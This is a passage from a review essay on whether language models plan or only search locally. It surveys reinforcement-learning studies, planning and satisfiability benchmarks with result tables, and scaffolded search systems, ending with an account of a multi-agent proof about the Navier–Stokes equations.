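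Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, offer an explanation that reconciles much of this with the sceptics' results. Gains at each step multiply over a long chain, as in Lu and colleagues' formula for wandering models. If training raises the chance of getting each step right from 0.3 to 0.7, the chance of solving a five-step problem rises from about 0.24% to about 17%. The model can now solve problems that seemed out of reach, only because it has become more reliable at steps it could already do.

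To test this, they trained models on single operations in invented algebras and tested them on problems with two to five operations. In one algebra, the model adds letters position by position, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z, so "A, C, Z" plus "B, B, C" makes "B, D, B". Of the problems that the models had failed in all 128 attempts before this training, the trained models could solve 22.6% at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on those was 60%. Accuracy on the individual steps predicted accuracy on whole problems well. Llama and Gemma models got worse at some operations they had previously done well.

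Wang, Li and colleagues call this a new capability, though Yue and colleagues could reasonably call it sharpening. A model that succeeds on 0.24% of attempts has about a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 2,000 attempts. The two groups mostly agree about how training changes the probabilities, but disagree about how rarely a model can succeed and still count as having the capability.

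More reliable steps can't be the whole explanation, however. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, reinforcement learning on single operations raised accuracy on unfamiliar chains by 10.0 points, to 14.8%, while reinforcement learning on three-operation chains raised it by 37.8 points, to 42.6%. The models seem to have needed practice at passing one result to the next.

A model that learns two skills separately can't always combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a model learned pairs of mathematical skills separately and often scored above 69% on each, but it did not reliably solve problems that needed both. Its accuracy on problems that called for a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. Sun and colleagues suggest that skills are easier to combine in code because a program can often include two parts side by side, while a mathematics problem may require a new idea for connecting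 them.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), a transformer first learned to rewrite strings in an artificial grammar by replacing a symbol with a longer string or doing the reverse. Because the researchers wrote the grammar, a program could label every step as a basic rule, a valid shortcut or a mistake. Pretraining included no shortcuts, but the model used them after reinforcement learning. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which uses the same kind of grammar, reports that after reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers helped early on, then stalled.

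These results are difficult to explain as a simple reweighting of old answers, but they could still come from local search. A local search can gain new moves, including shortcuts that cover several steps at once, which let the model make more progress per move without looking further ahead.

### Learning to find routes

Most of these tasks require a model to carry out steps correctly, with little choice about which steps to take. Finding a route through a graph is closer to planning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied this task in a single-layer transformer. Each point in the graph had its own token, and the model had to write a route from a given start to a given target. In one version the points were arrangements of blocks in Blocksworld, and the links were legal moves.

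Ordinary training on example routes provably teaches the model to copy frequencies. Given a current point and a target, it chooses each next point as often as the examples did. It doesn't combine routes, so examples that go from A to B and from B to C don't teach it that A can reach C. Reinforcement learning does better because the model tries new routes and learns from the ones that work. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no penalty for moving away from the base model, each basic reinforcement-learning update is the same as ordinary training on the correct routes the model has just produced, so the advantage comes from the better examples that exploration supplies.

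The drawback of reinforcement learning is that the model's routes become less varied, and the proof shows that this continues even after the model solves every training problem. In the experiment, the model ended up with a single route for each pair of points, and further training then made it worse on new pairs. A penalty for moving away from the base model preserved more variety but lowered training accuracy.

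Wang, Shen and colleagues also tried Q-learning, an older method that uses value backup. It trains each move's score to equal the immediate reward plus the best score available from the next point. When they rewarded only a complete valid route, the scores collapsed towards the same value and the model failed. When they instead rewarded reaching the target and penalised illegal moves, the scores settled at 1 for moves that were legal and left the target reachable, 0 for moves that met only one of these conditions, and −1 for moves that met neither. The model also kept several good routes.

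A model with these scores can choose well without looking ahead, like an agent that looks up how far each state is from the goal. The planning happened during training, and the model stores the results. The proofs assume that the model's choice depends only on its current point and its target, so it can't explore a route before choosing. They show that reinforcement learning can improve performance on planning problems without producing a planner, but not what it does in a much larger model that writes out its reasoning.

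Another approach is to teach a model the search itself. Stream of Search, a 2024 paper by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, used Countdown, a number puzzle like the 24 Game but with a target that changes. Simple search programs worked through the puzzles and recorded everything they tried, including dead ends and returns to earlier points. A transformer trained from scratch on these records solved about half of the new puzzles, while one trained only on the best solutions solved about a quarter. After further training on its own successful attempts, the first model solved some puzzles that none of the original programs could.

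This is good evidence that a model can learn to search in writing. In Countdown, the search decides the answer fairly directly, because the model tries a sequence of operations, checks whether the result hits the target, and if so gives that sequence as its answer. Irrelevant search records also helped in Valmeekam and colleagues' mazes, which is a reason for caution. But a record of a different puzzle can't help a Countdown model much in finding a sum that works for this one.

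Reinforcement learning also produces some of this ability without any search records. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Training improved performance on puzzles with more numbers than the models had practised with, and on solutions whose trees had unfamiliar shapes. The models remained weak on trees that branch mostly to the right, such as 50 − (6 × (3 + 4)), where the model has to write 50 before it has calculated what to subtract. Weak lookahead would explain this difficulty, but the result doesn't prove it is the cause.

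### Knowing the right choice and making another

A model might learn to write a good evaluation but not act on it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a game in which a player presses one of several buttons on each turn. Each button gives a random reward, with an average specific to that button. A good player has to try the buttons enough to find the best one, even though trying a new button may mean a smaller reward on that turn.

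Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 played games with ten buttons and 50 turns. The models tended to settle early on whichever button had done best so far. With written reasoning, the smallest tried 40% of the buttons on average and the two larger ones 65%. Without it, all three tried about 25%. This is a very simple form of myopic choice, because the information a new button might provide is more useful on later turns than on the present one.

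The researchers then asked the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, to use a standard method called the upper confidence bound. This method scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the player presses it, then picks the button with the highest score. The model's written calculation identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet in 64% of the cases where the calculation was correct, the model pressed the best button among those it had already tried. It pressed the button with the highest calculated score only about a quarter of the time.

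The model wrote out a correct evaluation that took the future into account, but its choice usually didn't follow from it. On the turns where it didn't, the model wasn't planning in the strict sense. This matters for every test that relies on reading a trace, because a trace can contain a correct evaluation that the model didn't act on.

Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models on the rewards from many such games, and both played better. The share of buttons the smallest model tried rose by 12 percentage points, and a bonus for pressing untried ones raised it further. They report that training also narrows the gap between knowing and doing. At noughts and crosses, the smallest model went from losing nearly every game against a strong tree-search program to drawing on average. That is impressive for a model of 2 billion parameters, but the game has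 only a few thousand possible positions, so learned responses could account for much of the improvement.

Written reasoning was important to the result. Without it, reinforcement learning barely brought the smallest model up to the level it had reached with written reasoning and no training. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate a program that followed the upper confidence bound, it played about as well as the program, with or without written calculations. A model can therefore learn to behave like a forward-looking method without writing out the method's steps. All the trained models in this study are small and fairly old by current standards. The researchers expect larger models to behave similarly but did not test this.

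### Better habits or a way of planning

The best evidence for tuned local search is the crossover in pass@*k*, the low perplexity of trained answers, and the steady loss of variety. Karan and Du's sampler, which recovered much of the benefit on one set of problems without any training, is also consistent with this. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise found that training changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. The button-pressing models' early greedy choices suggest how this kind of search behaves before training corrects it, and their partial improvement suggests that training often corrects it by instilling a better habit.

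With Manufactoria, the string functions and the rewrite grammar, training taught the model procedures that it previously couldn't carry out, or could carry out only extremely rarely, rather than just making it use old answers more often. But a model can learn a procedure without learning to plan. Computing *g*(*f*(*x*)), for example, means applying *f* and then *g*, with no alternatives to compare.

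Only tasks where a later result decides between earlier options, such as Countdown, can show that a model has acquired a planning procedure. The star graphs of Xu and colleagues are a cleaner example, because their models learned from final answers alone to trace a route back from the target, and could do so on new graphs. Training on outcomes can therefore teach a model to plan, at least over a few steps of a regular problem. It is much less certain how often ordinary reinforcement learning does this, because most of these studies measure only whether the model got better. Applying the value-backup test to the same model before and after training would check this directly.

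## Performance on formal planning problems

Most tests of network internals and written reasoning use small tasks, such as couplets, star graphs and four-in-a-row. Formal planning problems can be much larger, and a program can still check every plan exactly. Researchers can make a problem harder by adding blocks or packages, and they can generate new problems whose solutions no model has seen.

Researchers can obfuscate a problem by replacing its words with random strings, so that "drive truck1 from Paris to London" might become "kzq r7 m2 x9". A language model that still succeeds can't be relying on what it knows about trucks and cities, or on having seen the same wording before. But it could recognise the structure of a familiar puzzle, such as Sokoban, and apply what it has learned about solving it. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the model may have planned badly or just mixed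 up the strings in a long trace.

### From PlanBench to competition problems

Much of the evidence for the argument that language models cannot plan came from PlanBench, a set of test problems that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer, but GPT-4 failed most of them. Some early models solved none when the problems' wording was obfuscated.

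Some newer models do very well on PlanBench. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, tested models on four of its problem sets, two of them obfuscated. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97–99% of the problems in every set without an external planner. GPT-5.4 solved only 7–49%, well below the 77% average of the smaller GPT-5-mini. This gap probably has more to do with how the models ran than with how well they can plan. GPT-5-mini also marked the answers by comparing them with reference solutions, so these scores are less reliable than those from a plan checker.

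Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used a plan checker and much harder problems. The 2026 version tests models up to Gemini 3.1 Pro on 360 newly generated problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt at each problem and no tools. The prompt contained the formal description, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Three conventional planners, two of them winners at the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes per problem.

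| System | Problems solved, ordinary names | Problems solved, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planner is too small to mean much, because scores vary by chance when each problem is attempted only once. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 35 Blocksworld problems with ordinary names and 39 with obfuscated ones. But the results refute the claim that language models can't produce valid plans by themselves. Obfuscation also lowers scores much less than it used to. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems when they were obfuscated and GPT-5 solved 26% fewer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only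 6% fewer.

Despite the random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the domain in its traces. It did so for Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never for the other four.

| Domain | Task | Best of the three planners | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | Paint a floor pattern with robots | 21 | 25 | 18 |
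| Sokoban | Push boxes onto targets | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 31 | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet | 34 | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts | 38 | 45 | 44 |

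With obfuscation, the model solved seven fewer problems in the four domains it recognised and seven fewer in the four it didn't. Recognition therefore doesn't seem to explain why its performance fell so little, although a model could use a familiar structure without naming it in the trace.

The model also wrote many more reasoning tokens on obfuscated problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. The planners use far less computation, typically finishing in seconds on a single processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. A planner is therefore usually the better choice for a problem already written in PDDL.

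### What a long valid plan shows

The strongest models wrote several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 found a valid 1,729-step plan for a lift problem. If a model got each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 200-step plan would be valid only 13% of the time. At 99.9%, it would be valid 82% of the time. A model that regularly writes valid plans this long must apply the rules very accurately. GPT-4 Turbo often got the effects of actions wrong, so it could not have written such plans regularly.

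But a model can apply the rules accurately without searching. In Blocksworld, Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal towers from the bottom up. This well-known recipe solves every ordinary Blocksworld problem and moves each block at most twice. Someone who follows it has to keep track of where the blocks are, but never has to compare alternative plans or undo a decision. A valid plan for 400 blocks might therefore consist of several hundred repetitions of the same two kinds of move.

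The recipe wastes moves when most of the goal is already true. If ten blocks stand in one tower and only the top two are in the wrong order, the recipe takes 18 moves, nine to dismantle the tower and nine to rebuild it, but four are enough. Because Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, either plan would count as correct. Requiring the shortest plan would give much better evidence of search, and they note that conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at that task.

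In Spanner, a recipe can avoid even a trap that seems to require lookahead. In the standard version, the agent walks one way along a path to a gate, and each spanner tightens only one nut. If the agent arrives with too few spanners, it can't go back for more. LAMA solved only 15 of the 45 problems, probably because some of its estimates ignore the facts that an action deletes, and so don't account for spanners being used up. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45. They might have foreseen getting stuck at the gate, but the rule "pick up every spanner you pass" also solves these problems without foresight.

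The scores in other domains are harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the planners on Sokoban, which has no comparably simple recipe, as expected if the model relies on recipes. But it also did worse on the lift problems, which can be solved with a simple recipe of fetching each passenger in turn and taking them to their floor. Some of those plans run to more than 1,400 steps, so the model may use the right recipe and still make a mistake or run out of space. The 15 Sokoban levels it solved are also weak evidence of search, since the easiest levels have only one box.

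A model that learned its recipe in training is using an amortised policy, but one that worked the recipe out from the rules by considering what different approaches would lead to has planned, even if it then carried out the steps mechanically. Corrêa and colleagues saw both domain-specific methods and general problem-solving in Gemini's traces, but didn't measure how often each produced the plan. Changing a rule so that the recipe fails, for example by leaving room on the table for only three blocks, could show which one a model relies on. A planner would adapt to the new rule, whereas a model that depended on the recipe would run out of space.

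### Checking moves and knowing what is reachable

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test the parts of planning separately and reach a less favourable conclusion. Their 1,040 questions are of eight types. Some are about single moves, such as which actions the rules allow now or what an action would change. Others are about everything that could happen later, such as which facts can never become true or which must become true at some point in any valid plan. In the three-block problem, for example, every valid plan must clear the top of A at some point.

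They then asked how many separate abilities would best explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version that fitted best, after a penalty for complexity, a model with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ answers a question with difficulties *b*₁ and *b*₂ correctly with probability

*p* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂)

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Because the two parts multiply, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on the first part and a 10% chance on the second gets the answer right only 9% of the time.

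The first ability mostly concerns individual moves, and the second mostly concerns what is reachable. Only the first improved with model size and written reasoning. In a regression, the coefficient for the logarithm of model size was 4.34 for the first ability and 0.07 for the second. Written reasoning raised the first by 1.81 and lowered the second by 0.39. Letting the model keep notes in files while it searched didn't improve the second ability either.

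These numbers describe fitted abilities, so larger models could still have scored better on questions about which facts are reachable. With written reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B answered 56.9% of these questions correctly, about twice the average across models. The formula attributes such gains to an increase in the first ability, which raises the product of the two abilities even when the second stays the same.

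When Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of reachable facts, its score on those questions rose to 70.0%. A partial list misled it, and its score fell to 36.9%. When it had to write its own program to list the reachable facts, it scored 35.4%, mostly because it translated the problem incorrectly. The model was evidently better at using a list than at producing one. But on questions about which actions can never become possible, it scored only 10.0% even with the full list, so producing the list can't be its only difficulty.

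### Whether model size explains the disagreement

Huang and colleagues tested no model with more than 27 billion parameters, whereas DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. A different test suggests that the strongest models don't share the weakness. Koussios, Jäger and colleagues (2026), in *PetriBench*, used Petri nets, in which moves called transitions take tokens from some places and add tokens to others. The arrangement of tokens is the state. One task is to count the different states that are reachable within three moves. Another is to decide whether a given transition can ever happen, where guessing would score 50%. These are the results at the hardest level:

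| Model | Reasoning effort | Correct count of reachable states | Correct on whether a transition can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 12.8% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 57.8% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Medium | 67.0% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | High | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Extra high | 72.2% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Medium | 0.0% | 45.0% |
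| Gemma 4 31B | High | 0.2% | 48.5% |

Gemma, about as large as the biggest models Huang and colleagues tested, gained almost nothing from more reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained enormously. Koussios and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Sol to help classify a sample of errors. As reasoning effort rose, mistakes in applying individual transitions stayed fairly constant, while failures to search widely enough and invalid conclusions about the whole net became less common. This is nearly the reverse of what Huang and colleagues found, although the classification is approximate and the two tests measure different things.

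Parameter count alone probably isn't the reason. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B are several times larger than Gemma, yet they also counted no hard nets correctly and were near chance on the other task. Their tighter output limits, of 16,000 and 8,192 tokens respectively, may have hurt them. Training and room to reason seem to matter at least as much as size. With reasoning mode off, GPT-5.6 Sol could still write long derivations on request, but it tended to assert intermediate results without working them out, and it scored about as well as random guessing across the benchmark.

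The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to. A model with a good procedure for solving Spanner problems can produce a valid plan without being able to identify which actions have become impossible, so it could do well on the problems of Corrêa and colleagues and badly on those of Huang and colleagues.

### Problems with no known recipe

Satisfiability problems, introduced earlier with WalkSAT, are a test that leaves less room for recipes. In 3-SAT, every clause contains three variables or their negations. A random assignment makes a clause false only if all three parts are false, which happens one time in eight. The average number of solutions to a random formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses is therefore 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ, a special case of an expression in *BeyondBench* (2025).

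With 10 variables, this gives about 71 solutions for 20 clauses, three for 43 clauses and 0.02 for 80 clauses. A model can do well at either extreme without much reasoning, because many assignments work when there are few clauses, and "no solution" is nearly always right when there are many. Large random formulas shift from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable at about 4.27 clauses per variable. Near this point, a solution is about as likely to exist as not, so a model can't guess the answer from the number of clauses, and simple rules for choosing values often lead to dead ends. Conventional solvers also take longest here.

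*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested models on formulas with up to 10 variables, rewritten as puzzles about ordering food that satisfies everyone. Near the hardest point, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models without special training in reasoning dropped to about 10% accuracy. They did better on formulas with more solutions, as a model that guessed would. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher in the hard region than the others did in the easy ones, and its accuracy barely depended on the number of solutions.

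R1's traces looked more like systematic search than like WalkSAT. R1 set a variable, worked out what followed, and returned to an earlier choice when it reached a contradiction. This is a written form of value backup, because a later state's failure changes an earlier decision. But R1 overlooked clauses, treated variables as still set after undoing them, and sometimes stopped before trying every branch. Its search was less orderly on the food puzzles than on the plain formulas. GPT-4o made greedy choices and never backtracked.

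These descriptions rest on a close reading of selected traces, and the fall in accuracy near the hardest point is weaker evidence than it looks. Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, compared two families of unsatisfiable formulas with nearly the same number of clauses per variable. A conventional solver hit up to 51 times as many dead ends on one family as on the other. If failed search caused the models' errors, the models should have done worse on that family. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 3 did, by 20 and 17 percentage points, but Llama 4 did 32 points better. On another type of formula, renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy by 93 points, although the logic was unchanged. Difficulty for a solver therefore does not reliably predict difficulty for these models, none of which had R1's kind of training.

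Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested newer models on larger formulas. They built pairs of formulas that differ by one small edit, such as a flipped literal, so that one has a solution and the other doesn't. A model gets credit only if it is right about both, so always answering "satisfiable" scores zero and random guessing scores about 25%. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right with 25 variables, which allow more than 33 million possible assignments. With 50 variables it got 35%, and most of its runs timed out. These pairs had between 3.5 and 4 clauses per variable, a little below the ratio at which formulas are hardest. In a separate test with 75 variables and ratios on both sides of that point, GPT-5 was the only model that answered "satisfiable" steadily less often as clauses were added, but its answers changed much more gradually than the correct answers did.

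GPT-5 did much better on 2-SAT, where each clause has only two variables, and its performance stayed strong at 50 variables. An efficient method exists for 2-SAT, but nobody has found one for 3-SAT. The contrast is consistent with GPT-5 carrying out known procedures well and struggling with long searches. GPT-5 could still be searching on 3-SAT but running out of time, as would any solver that had to write out each step in words.

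## Search organised outside the model

A system can find valid plans even if the part that proposes them has no foresight. For example, a program that picks three legal moves at random for the three-block problem produces the shortest plan about once in 54 attempts. If a second program checks each attempt and rejects those that miss the goal, the pair has a 99% chance of finding a valid plan within 250 attempts. The whole system plans in the strict sense, because it accepts a plan based on where it leads, but only the checker evaluates the plans.

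A language model makes far better guesses than a random program, but a scaffolded system's success still doesn't show whether the model inside it planned, searched locally or just made many good guesses. To find out, we need to know which part of the system proposes options, which evaluates them, and which records what the system has tried.

### A model that proposes and a checker that rejects

LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the simplest case. The model reads the problem, guesses a whole plan and, if necessary, translates it into the format the checkers need. The checkers then test the plan against the rules, and a controller combines their feedback into a new prompt. The feedback can be as brief as "try again" or can list every mistake. The loop ends when the plan passes all the checks for hard requirements, or when the system reaches its limit of attempts.

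The checkers make the system sound, meaning that it never returns a plan that breaks the rules as the checkers understand them. They can't guarantee that it will find a plan whenever one exists. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) points out that this second property, called completeness, depends on whether the model can produce all the relevant candidates.

With up to 15 rounds of feedback, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems, but only about 10% of them when the researchers obfuscated the names. In single attempts without a checker, GPT-4 had solved 34% and 4%. If every attempt at every problem had those chances of success, 15 independent attempts without feedback would solve 99.8% of the ordinary problems and 48% of the obfuscated ones. The loop did worse, presumably because the model almost never solves some problems however often it tries. A checker and repeated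 attempts help a lot, but these results don't show that the model learns anything from the checker's objections. Comparing detailed objections with a bare "try again" would test whether it does.

### Tree search over written steps

In LLM-Modulo, the model writes a complete plan before anything evaluates it. Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method from Shunyu Yao and colleagues, evaluates partial solutions. A program prompts the model for several possible next steps, prompts it to rate how promising each result looks, and extends the best ones. If a branch fails, the program can return to an earlier point and try another.

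In the 24 Game with 12, 13, 2 and 8, the model might suggest 13 − 12, which leaves 1, 2 and 8, or 12 + 13, which leaves 25, 2 and 8 and cannot lead to 24. If the model rates the first higher, the program extends it with 1 + 2 = 3 and then 3 × 8 = 24. The program stores the tree and decides when to go back, so the model only has to suggest and judge one step at a time.

Kambhampati and colleagues regard the tree as little more than a way to generate varied prompts, and say that any guarantee comes from an external checker. That seems too dismissive, because the judgements of partial solutions do determine which branches the program explores. But those judgements may not be very good. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?*, compared several methods on 100 games, using the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5:

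| Method | Games solved | Positions examined |
|---|---|---|
| One written attempt | 17% | 1 |
| Majority vote over several attempts | 23% | 10 |
| Best of several attempts | 27% | 20 |
| Search guided by the model's suggestions and ratings | 35% | 124 |
| Depth-first search with no language model | 100% | 1,623 |

The tree doubled the model's score, but an ordinary search program solved every game without the model. Using the model made the search smaller, but the search missed some answers because the model sometimes failed to suggest the right step. Lin and colleagues fix this with a program that tries the model's suggestions first and then every step the model left out. This makes the search complete whatever the model suggests, and good suggestions make it faster.

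Width-based planners, used in conventional planning, discard a state unless it contains something new, such as a fact or a small combination of facts that was not true in any earlier state. In *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, Hamm and Ajanovic (2026) show a language model a new state and a list of the earlier ones, ask whether the new one is novel, and drop the branch if the model answers no.

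They tested this on Blocksworld with Qwen3-14B. With its reasoning mode on, the model alone solved 23 of 50 problems. A depth-first tree search solved 47, using an average of 330,000 tokens per problem. With novelty pruning, it solved 42 and used an average of 18,000 tokens. The gain over the model alone is less certain than it looks, because they limited the tree search to problems with plans of at most eight moves.

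In a separate test, the model recognised repeated states perfectly. But when there were no repeats and it had to discard states with too little new content, it got at most 1 of 50 right. So the pruning mostly stops the search from revisiting states, which is one of the faults that Lu and colleagues found in reasoning traces. Here the scaffold records the visited states and shows them to the model when needed.

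The researchers also helped the basic tree search, which solved no Blocksworld problems until they added an example to the prompt explaining the difference between picking up a block from the table and unstacking it from another block. With a plain prompt and no tree, GPT-5 solved every problem they gave it, so if it had also scored perfectly inside the tree, the tree would have deserved no credit.

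### Evolving programs

FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, search for programs whose output solves a problem. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. The scaffold selects some of the programs found so far, favouring high scores and variety, and puts them in the model's prompt. The model writes a new version. The evaluator runs and scores it, the scaffold stores the result, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

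This is stochastic local search as Hoos and Stützle define it. The candidates are programs, and a program's neighbours are the rewrites that the model might produce from it. Let *m* be the collection of stored programs and *x* the selection that goes into the prompt. The probability that the next program is *y* is then

step(*y*) = Σ select(*x* | *m*) × *p*(*y* | *x*)

where the sum runs over all possible selections. The scaffold's designers choose the first factor. The second is the language model's own probability of writing *y* after reading *x*, which is a learned proposal distribution. WalkSAT has the same structure, but with fixed moves.

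Evolutionary search fits the definition better than a reasoning trace does, because its evaluation is exact and its memory is limited. For example, *CreativeBench* (2026) ran an open imitation of AlphaEvolve that stored up to 1,000 programs. It divided them into five populations, called islands, and copied a tenth of the programs between islands every 50 generations. The islands keep one early success from taking over the whole search, much as random steps and restarts do in WalkSAT.

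The scaffold evaluates each program by its current score, not by how good later rewrites could make it, though keeping a variety of programs partly makes up for this. The model might still plan while writing a program, for instance by working out in its reasoning trace which of two algorithms would do better. The model can therefore plan within a system that only searches locally, or guess within one that plans.

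AlphaEvolve packed 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that their radii added up to 2.63586, a very slight improvement on earlier packings. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked how much of the success of such systems comes from the evolution. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. One method asked the model for programs independently and kept the best. The other showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores. Each method had $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models. Higher is better in all three of these examples:

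| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples that build on earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total radius of 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Smallest triangle formed by a set of points | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |

Independent samples matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and samples that built on earlier programs matched or beat it on six. Selecting for high scores therefore added little at this budget, which suggests that the results came mostly from the model's proposals. This evidence is limited because ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. The sphere problem may be an exception. AlphaEvolve has a huge lead there, but its budget is unknown and probably much larger, so the lead could come from more attempts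 or from better use of them.

People's contributions mattered more than the choice of search method. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in three out of three runs with expert hints in the prompt, but in only one out of three with a minimal prompt. On another problem, AlphaEvolve and all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, all the methods they tested reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

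### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. A fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof resolved one of the Millennium Prize problems and has been checked in the proof assistant Lean. About 10,000 agents, each a copy of a language model with tools, found it in 88 hours. It is hard to tell how much of the result came from the model and how much from the scaffold, because both were exceptional.

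OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the main published account of how the company organised the agents. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups whose members could message one another, and gave different groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down.

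OpenAI also gave the agents some problems that it expected to be easier, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved that question in about 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other problems, and put the Euler solution in the agents' prompts. During the run, they switched to a version of the model that had been trained further. They also had Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, collect the most useful insights from each group, and used these to prompt other groups, including the one that went on to find the proof. Metz, in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts, who compared the team's role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups".

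People did some of the planning at the highest level. They moved the agents to Navier–Stokes because of where they expected the Euler result to lead. The agents may have made many similar decisions among themselves, but OpenAI has not published the 2.7 million messages that would show whether they did.

We can't tell from OpenAI's account how many parallel attempts the run made. If the 10,000 agents had worked independently, the run would have succeeded about half the time with a 1 in 14,400 chance of each agent finding the proof, and almost certainly with a 90% chance. But the agents shared their results, so they did not make 10,000 separate attempts, and OpenAI doesn't report how many distinct approaches they tried or how many other groups came close.

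The role of checking in the discovery is equally unclear. GPT-6 Astra took a further 17 hours to verify the finished proof in Lean. This is very good evidence that the proof is correct, but it doesn't explain the discovery, which came earlier. OpenAI doesn't report how the agents tested partial results during the 88 hours. They might have used Lean, numerical experiments, or just one another's judgement.

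This gap matters because, with reliable checks along the way, a model can succeed with worse proposals. Suppose a proof depends on 20 decisions and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. If it learns whether it was right only at the end, it needs about 10⁴⁰ attempts on average. If a checker confirms each decision before the model moves on, it needs about 2,000 proposals in total. The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens, which is enough for 13 million complete attempts at 10,000 tokens each. Without checks along the way, a model would have to get each of the 20 decisions right about 44% of the time to be likely to succeed even once in that many attempts. This example is invented, but it shows why estimating the quality of the proposals requires knowing how the agents checked their work.

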